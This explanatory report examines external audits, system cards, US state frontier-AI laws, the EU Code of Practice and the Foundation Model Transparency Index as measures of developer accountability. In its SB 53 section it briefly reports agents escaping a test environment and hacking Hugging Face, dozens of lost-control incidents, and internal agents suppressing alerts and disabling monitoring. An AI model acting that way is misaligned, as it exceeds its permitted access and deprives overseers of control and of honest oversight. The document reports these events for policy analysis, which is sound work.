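# External Audits and Public Reporting as Measures of Accountability at AI Developers

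## What are external audits and public reports, and when do they measure accountability?

In an external audit of an AI developer, an independent party with access to non-public information examines whether the company's claims and practices meet stated criteria. A public report is the company's own account of how it tests its models, what risks it sees and what it does about them. Governments, customers and researchers use both to judge how responsibly AI companies handle the dangers of their products. Whether audits and reports can also measure a company's accountability depends on what accountability means and on what happens after the audit or report is finished.

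### The companies and what they publish

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws identify them by whether they use more than 10^26 computational operations to train a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a frontier system as one that is no more than about a year behind the best systems on general benchmarks.

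According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released two versions of the same model on November 9, 2026. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. To judge whether this arrangement is safe, an outsider would need to know what the model can do without the safeguards and how well the safeguards work, and Anthropic has most of that evidence.

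A safety framework is a developer's published rules for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its models. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds of dangerous capability, including two, labeled CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic checks each new model against these thresholds.

The results go into a model report, usually called a system card or model card, which companies publish along with the model. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had left it less certain. On automated research, the card cites outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in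 AI models, as consistent with Anthropic's view. How much weight that deserves depends on what kind of check METR carried out.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, inspection

People use terms such as "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of the field, Miranda Bogen (2025) of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, complains that what some call an evaluation can involve nearly the same techniques as what others call an audit. It therefore helps more to ask who checks, against what criteria, and with what access than to ask which techniques they use.

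| | Who checks | Against what criteria | With what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer or an outside tester | Often none; the aim is to measure what a model can do or tends to do | Often only the model |
| External audit | An independent party | The company's claims, its own framework, a law or an industry standard | Non-public records, systems and staff |
| Certification | A body that a law or scheme recognises | A list of requirements, which the model or company meets or fails | Whatever the scheme prescribes |
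| Government inspection | A public authority | Laws and regulations | Whatever the law lets the authority demand |

The boundaries between types of external review are not sharp. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, for instance, describes regulatory inspection as something both regulators and auditors do to check compliance with local rules and norms. Certification of frontier models is still mostly a proposal. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes plans for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models against specific claims or requirements. It also describes rival plans for a single testing body or for government approval before release.

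METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 shows how the three questions apply. METR had access to the model for ten business days through an API, the interface that software developers use, and ran five sets of tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building the model. METR (2026) stated that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The work was therefore an evaluation, with an independent tester but no rules to test against and little access beyond the model.

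METR has also done work much closer to an audit. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it read redacted and unredacted drafts of a document in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. For a later review of another risk report, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such reviews assess whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. METR itself treats the difference in access as important. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) referred readers to a separate assessment that drew on "much more internal information".

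Independence is also a matter of degree. Bogen judges it by who controls which systems the assessor sees, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are made public. The highest grade goes to assessors who face no constraint on their scope or on how they characterise their findings. METR took no payment for the Opus 5.5 evaluation, which removes one obvious source of pressure, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

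An audit's criteria need the same scrutiny. A compliance audit establishes whether a company followed a given set of rules, often its own framework. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether those rules and safeguards are good enough to keep risk acceptable. A company with an undemanding framework can pass a compliance audit easily but fail an adequacy assessment, and readers of the headline "independent audit finds no violations" cannot tell which of the two took place. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI companies, want audits to cover both, and propose four assurance levels to grade how much confidence each audit's conclusion deserves.

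### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the idea to Norman England, where William I required property holders to give a count of what they possessed. People now expect the authorities to account to citizens instead. Bovens thinks the term has become so broad that it "resembles a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposes a narrow definition to make it usable again.

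Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but writers on AI have adopted his scheme almost unchanged. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, likewise holds that accountability exists only when an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications are all present.

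Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, debate and a verdict are enough. Bovens argues that sanctions must also be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction doesn't have to be formal or actually imposed, and he counts bad publicity and a ruined career as sanctions. It can also come from someone other than the body hearing the account. Audit offices, for example, can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

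Voluntary audits, which matter a good deal for AI companies, are hard to classify. Bovens allows that an obligation can be self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as his example. But he also says the actor must feel obliged to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A developer seems to meet this condition if it has publicly committed to admitting a reviewer and would face consequences for backing out, but not if it invites a reviewer only when it expects good news.

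A developer can therefore be transparent without being accountable, and the reverse is also possible. A developer might publish everything, including test results, incident logs and the minutes of its safety meetings, but answer no questions about them. If no regulator has power over it and its customers have nowhere else to go, it is accountable to nobody, because there is no forum that can demand answers or impose consequences. Another developer might publish nothing but have to open its records to an inspector who can block a release, which makes it accountable to that inspector.

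*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's scheme to machine learning, reports the view that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The example of the inspector suggests amending this view slightly, to say that the information must reach the forum, which need not be the general public. Brundage and colleagues rest much of their case for audits on this point. They argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so outsiders cannot judge from publications alone how far to trust a company.

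Publication alone may still have some effect. Bovens mentions the school inspectors of Britain and the Netherlands, who put their reports online. He found little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds a forum to this kind of public pressure. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the law leaves companies to design and disclose their own practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

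### Indicators

Nobody can observe accountability directly, so anyone comparing companies on it needs an indicator, an observable quantity that stands for it. Validity is the degree to which an indicator tracks what it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater scoring twice, reach the same score.

A measure can be reliable without being valid, as measures of AI capability show. Training computation is fairly reliable, since two people with the same records should arrive at about the same number, but its validity is less certain. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how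 well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool. But it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in what they can do.

Indicators of accountability have the same problem. Two readers of a system card will nearly always agree on whether an outside party tested the model before release, but the answer is yes for both ten days of API access and months of work with unredacted files. Whether the outside party was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion is much closer to what Bovens means, but raters will disagree about it. Ratings of documents are also limited because a high rating applies to the company's reporting, which may or may not reflect its conduct. For example, the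 Norwegian research institute Simula compared system cards from three companies for transparency and verifiability, and its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes clear that the aim was not to evaluate the models.

### The chain from audit to conduct

Anyone who treats audits as a sign of accountability, and accountability as a sign of safer conduct, assumes five things: an audit takes place, it is competent, its findings are published, someone acts on them, and conduct improves. The last assumption goes beyond Bovens's definition of accountability, since a company can answer fully to a forum and still behave badly. If any of the five is false, the inference fails, even if the number of audits stays the same.

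A measure of accountability can go wrong at the first step, without anyone noticing, if a rater mistakes an evaluation for an audit. For example, METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 appears in Anthropic's system card, and a hurried rater could record it as an "external audit" even though METR had said that it was not checking compliance.

An auditor's competence depends on its tests as well as its staff. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR (2026) reported that it could not set an upper bound with those tasks. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. METR was open about all this,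 but an audit that used the same tasks to confirm that a model stayed below some limit would have the same weakness, and the auditor might be less open about it.

Later that month METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with unusually good access, including to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A company with that right can withhold or soften a finding without readers knowing. Companies' own reports can also leave out results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro listed tests without giving their results, and found several similar omissions in Anthropic's 150-page card.

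Even a sound, public finding may not lead to any change. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample size, questions and framing were too weak for the results to provide much evidence about the level of risk. Few companies invite outside criticism of this kind. But like the audit office Bovens describes, METR can expose a weak argument and cannot compel anyone to fix it. That takes a regulator, board or large customer willing to act on METR's findings, as a parliament can act on an audit office's.

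Finally, a company can respond to a review without changing what it does. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the company to update the public text to match the later one. Such a revision is a real response and improves the report, but it does not show whether Anthropic also monitors its models more closely. Outside the frontier companies, New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT judges that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

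Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers then fixed before release. Such fixes do not depend on publication, because testers can tell the developer directly. An indicator that counts only published findings would miss these fixes and underrate the company.

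## What must AI developers publish, and have they done so?

Until 2026, frontier developers in the United States published safety frameworks and model reports because they had promised to or chose to. California made both compulsory on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the EU, developers report mainly to a regulator, and the public sees a summary.

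All these systems rely on the developer's own account. An outsider can usually tell whether a document appeared on time, but it is much harder to find out whether the document is true and complete.

### Who has to report

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies as soon as a developer begins training a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and New York adopted these thresholds in March 2026, when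 she signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law.

The training threshold may leave out important models. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so SB 53 required no model report for them if Anthropic counts operations the way the statute does. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another company could lawfully publish nothing about a similar model. Outsiders would struggle to challenge that decision because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

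### What the public documents must contain

A large frontier developer in California must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of internal deployment. The law sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

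The developer must then follow its published framework, so breaking a promise in it also breaks the law. The developer can still change its promises, but if a change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a model report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and contact details. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow the framework. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

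"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The definition is narrow enough to exclude a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one person at a time, however many people it harms in total.

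A company can satisfy the law with a summary that omits the test materials and raw results a reader would need to check it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes a little further by requiring machine-readable summaries, which should at least make it easier to compare companies.

### What only the state sees

Under these laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Use by the company's own staff does not trigger a model report, even if it lasts for months. Instead, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All three states exempt these summaries from public records requests.

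Incident reports are confidential too. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains access to model weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

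If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Ordinary deadlines are longer and vary by state.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement: January 1, 2027. Framework and audits: January 1, 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
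| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Anonymised state report on incidents | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

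The laws also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, if the state designates one. California could then receive no reports, because the federal rule does not have to require developers to notify the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* avoids this by requiring developers to send New York a copy of whatever they send to the federal government.

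States can also learn of problems from employees. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents who tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that the attorney general will start publishing anonymised annual reports on these disclosures in 2027. Until then, outsiders have no official figures for incidents or employee complaints.

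New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement in which a large developer names its owners and its contacts for regulators. Developers also pay for the administration of the law. New York's office can write further reporting rules without a new statute. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

All three laws let a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. None of the laws provides for an official to approve redactions beforehand, and readers cannot verify the reasons given.

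Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large ones also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clauses cover only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the laws but face no fine for neglecting them. The fines are small even for large developers. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer, although a series of violations could cost more. The threat of publicity and litigation probably matters more to these companies than the fine.

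### Europe's confidential reports and the G7's questionnaire

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can show they meet their obligations for such models by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

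Under the Code, a developer sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer must argue that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and identify conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. It must also describe its evaluations and safeguards and supply any available reports from the external evaluators that the Code generally requires it to use. The report is much closer to what a critical reader would want than the summaries SB 53 requires.

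Only the AI Office can scrutinise developers' full frameworks and model reports. Developers need only publish summaries of these, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public cannot tell from a summary how good the full report was or whether the AI Office objected to it.

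The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

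The OECD runs the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework for the G7. Organisations fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025. Their answers are easier to compare than system cards because everyone is asked the same questions, but they describe a company's general practices more than any particular model.

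### Late and missing reports in 2025

Several companies were slow to publish model reports when this was still voluntary. Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

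Outsiders could establish these dates, but they could not tell whether a company had finished its safety tests before release and was merely late in writing them up, or had released the model without finishing them.

SB 53 would treat the companies' explanations differently. Calling a release experimental would help only if its primary purpose was to develop or evaluate the model, which is hard to argue for a product open to the general public. "Not a frontier model" would be a complete defence if training had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Critics could dispute that number, but only the company would know it.

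### The first year of SB 53

The first prominent complaint came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke that framework and therefore the law.

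*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the dispute was about one passage in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project read it as requiring special safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving people or hiding abilities, for any model with high cybersecurity risk, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

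Outsiders could read the framework and judge its wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did so and thought it was unambiguous. The claim about autonomy was much harder to check. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's claim less plausible but does not refute it.

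Good faith might not be enough to protect OpenAI in court, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers a company's statements but not its duty to comply with its own framework. A judge would have to decide what the framework required. A company that writes a vague framework has more room to argue that it complied, and the law does little to discourage vagueness. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more than adopting a plan of one's own choice and being honest about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

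In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control, for its Astra models, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Outsiders can check for a missing document far more easily than they can evaluate a judgment about autonomy, if the framework specifies what the company will publish and when.

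In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's position was that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising, because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack only if the harm is catastrophic. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. Even OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

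California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to open a formal investigation of the hack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena. He sued on November 16. The department's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

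California's complaint against OpenAI, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most and could not have known how many were undisclosed. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish incidents, so the gap doesn't necessarily violate it. According to Xinhua, the legal grounds are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation of that law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

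OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the fourth kind of critical safety incident more closely than the hack does, although it would qualify only if the agents had used deception and catastrophic risk had materially increased. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, because such reports are confidential.

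Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see SB 53 as a first step whose value depends on choices the state has yet to make, including how detailed frameworks must be. Their judgment is well informed but not detached, because contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services itself.

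### How securities filings compare

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it came under a much older system of public reporting. A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then report periodically for as long as the public can trade its shares.

SEC rules list the items a company must cover in its filings, and accounting standards determine how it calculates revenue or profit, so investors can compare Anthropic with Microsoft. California's legislature declared in SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" on AI safety was necessary, but left the tests, thresholds and format to each developer. Two developers can therefore run entirely different tests and both report a low risk that their models would help someone build a biological weapon.

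An independent accountant must also audit the annual accounts. The accountant's opinion covers the financial statements but not a company's descriptions of the dangers of its technology. Anthropic's listing has therefore given the public audited revenue figures but no audited safety test results. If Anthropic tells investors that its models could behave in unintended ways, nobody has audited that statement or the equivalent passage in a system card.

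The greatest difference is in liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement without proving intent to deceive. The company has very few defences, while directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing they took reasonable care. Damages depend on what investors lost and can run to billions of dollars for a large offering. SB 53 gives members of the public no comparable right to sue over a misleading safety report.

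That liability can extend to claims about safety, but only if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important in deciding whether to buy. A developer could therefore conceal a danger that falls mainly on third parties and has little effect on its profits without necessarily misleading its shareholders in the legal sense. The state laws, by contrast, count deaths, injuries and damage to property, and expressly exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares.

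## How much do the published reports reveal?

The state laws let developers decide most of what goes into their model reports, so the reports vary widely. Researchers have used two main measures of what companies reveal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers almost everything a company could disclose about a model, from its training data to its customers. A reporting standard called STREAM is much narrower and assesses how well a model report describes tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

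### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the Index, scores 13 companies and the flagship model each had in May 2025 on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computation and money. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its usage rules. Every indicator is worth one point, so naming a model's distribution channels counts as much as naming the outside parties that tested it for dangers.

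The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the report themselves from the companies' public documents. Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. That is good reliability, although two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would agree slightly more than half the time.

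Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, and many later exchanged emails and met with the researchers. On average, companies clarified or added to their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

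| Company | Score in 2025 (out of 100) | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New in 2025 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
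| Alibaba | 26 | New in 2025 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New in 2025 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New in 2025 | Researchers |

### Did companies become less transparent in 2025?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The 17-point fall is hard to interpret as a trend because the researchers changed the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. Some also became stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically optimised in the later stages of training.

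The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025, only five or six points less than in 2024, and the stricter indicators may account for some of that drop. The scores of these nine moved in very different directions, as the table shows.

Another complication is that all nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Reports written by companies averaged 54 points, and those written by the researchers averaged 25. Some of this gap exists because companies can reveal things that no outsider could find. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive.

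The rise in scores in 2024 also needs careful interpretation. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers 14 developers, compared with 10 in 2023, on the same indicators. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit it. Companies responded by publishing new information on about 17 indicators each, so the public did learn more, but largely because the researchers had asked for it.

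The best evidence of a real decline in 2025 is that companies stopped disclosing specific facts. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, and OpenAI no longer named its cloud provider. Meta had once reported training on 16,000 Nvidia chips, but now it gave only the type of chip, and it released no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part in the index. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted submitted reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

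The 2025 edition is still the latest. A journal has since published the paper, so a citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the same scores. The scores are for models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old, and they predate SB 53. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

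### Who discloses what

Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. On average they earned 15% of the available points in that category, compared with 25% for usage data and 26% for computation. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of training.

Developers have obvious motives for some of this secrecy. They are fighting copyright lawsuits over training data, and they regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Google told the researchers that figures on computation could help competitors reconstruct its methods and attackers find weaknesses. But security doesn't rule out all disclosure. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, earned the point for describing how they protect model weights from theft.

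Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. This explanation is a conjecture, though it is consistent with the five companies' scores. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

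The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it and so have reason to ask how the developer made it. Wan and colleagues also take the wide spread of scores as a sign that transparency is largely a matter of choice. That is plausible, but the choice is probably easier for some companies. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. AI21 Labs once reported using 6 × 10^23 operations to train a model, less than a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but a frontier developer would give away more valuable secrets by doing so.

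### What a reader learns from one point

To earn the point for risk evaluation, a developer must test its model's risks before release and publish the results at release. IBM earned it by listing its model's scores on the ATTAQ test for seven kinds of harm. The scores, where higher is better, ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception.

IBM's scores show which harms it tested for and that the model did slightly worse on personal information than on the rest. But IBM gives no threshold or comparison, so the reader cannot tell whether 0.81 is good enough. The scores are for Granite 3.0, although the flagship in the Index is Granite 3.3. The categories, which include discrimination and substance abuse, also have little to do with the catastrophic risks in SB 53.

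IBM did make its results possible to check. It was the only company to publish the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. For most companies there is a large gap between disclosing a result and disclosing enough to verify it:

| | Companies that published results (of 13) | Companies that let outsiders reproduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Tests of risks | 4 | 1 |
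| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or repeated one from its training data.

A vague disclosure can fail to earn a point. One indicator is whether a developer discloses how it acquires training data. OpenAI replied that o3's data included public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records a score of 0 for this answer. Someone who knew nothing about AI would still learn something from it, so a yes-or-no score can hide small amounts of disclosure.

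Conversely, a company can generally earn a point without revealing the fact in question if it lacks the information and names the party that has it. Writer was honest about what it did not know, and this rule probably helps explain how it earned every point for usage data even though no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

The information can also be hard to find. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same public sources as the human researchers. The agent found information the humans had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the humans found more than the agent on eight. Ordinary readers will miss more than these specialists, who spend weeks on the task.

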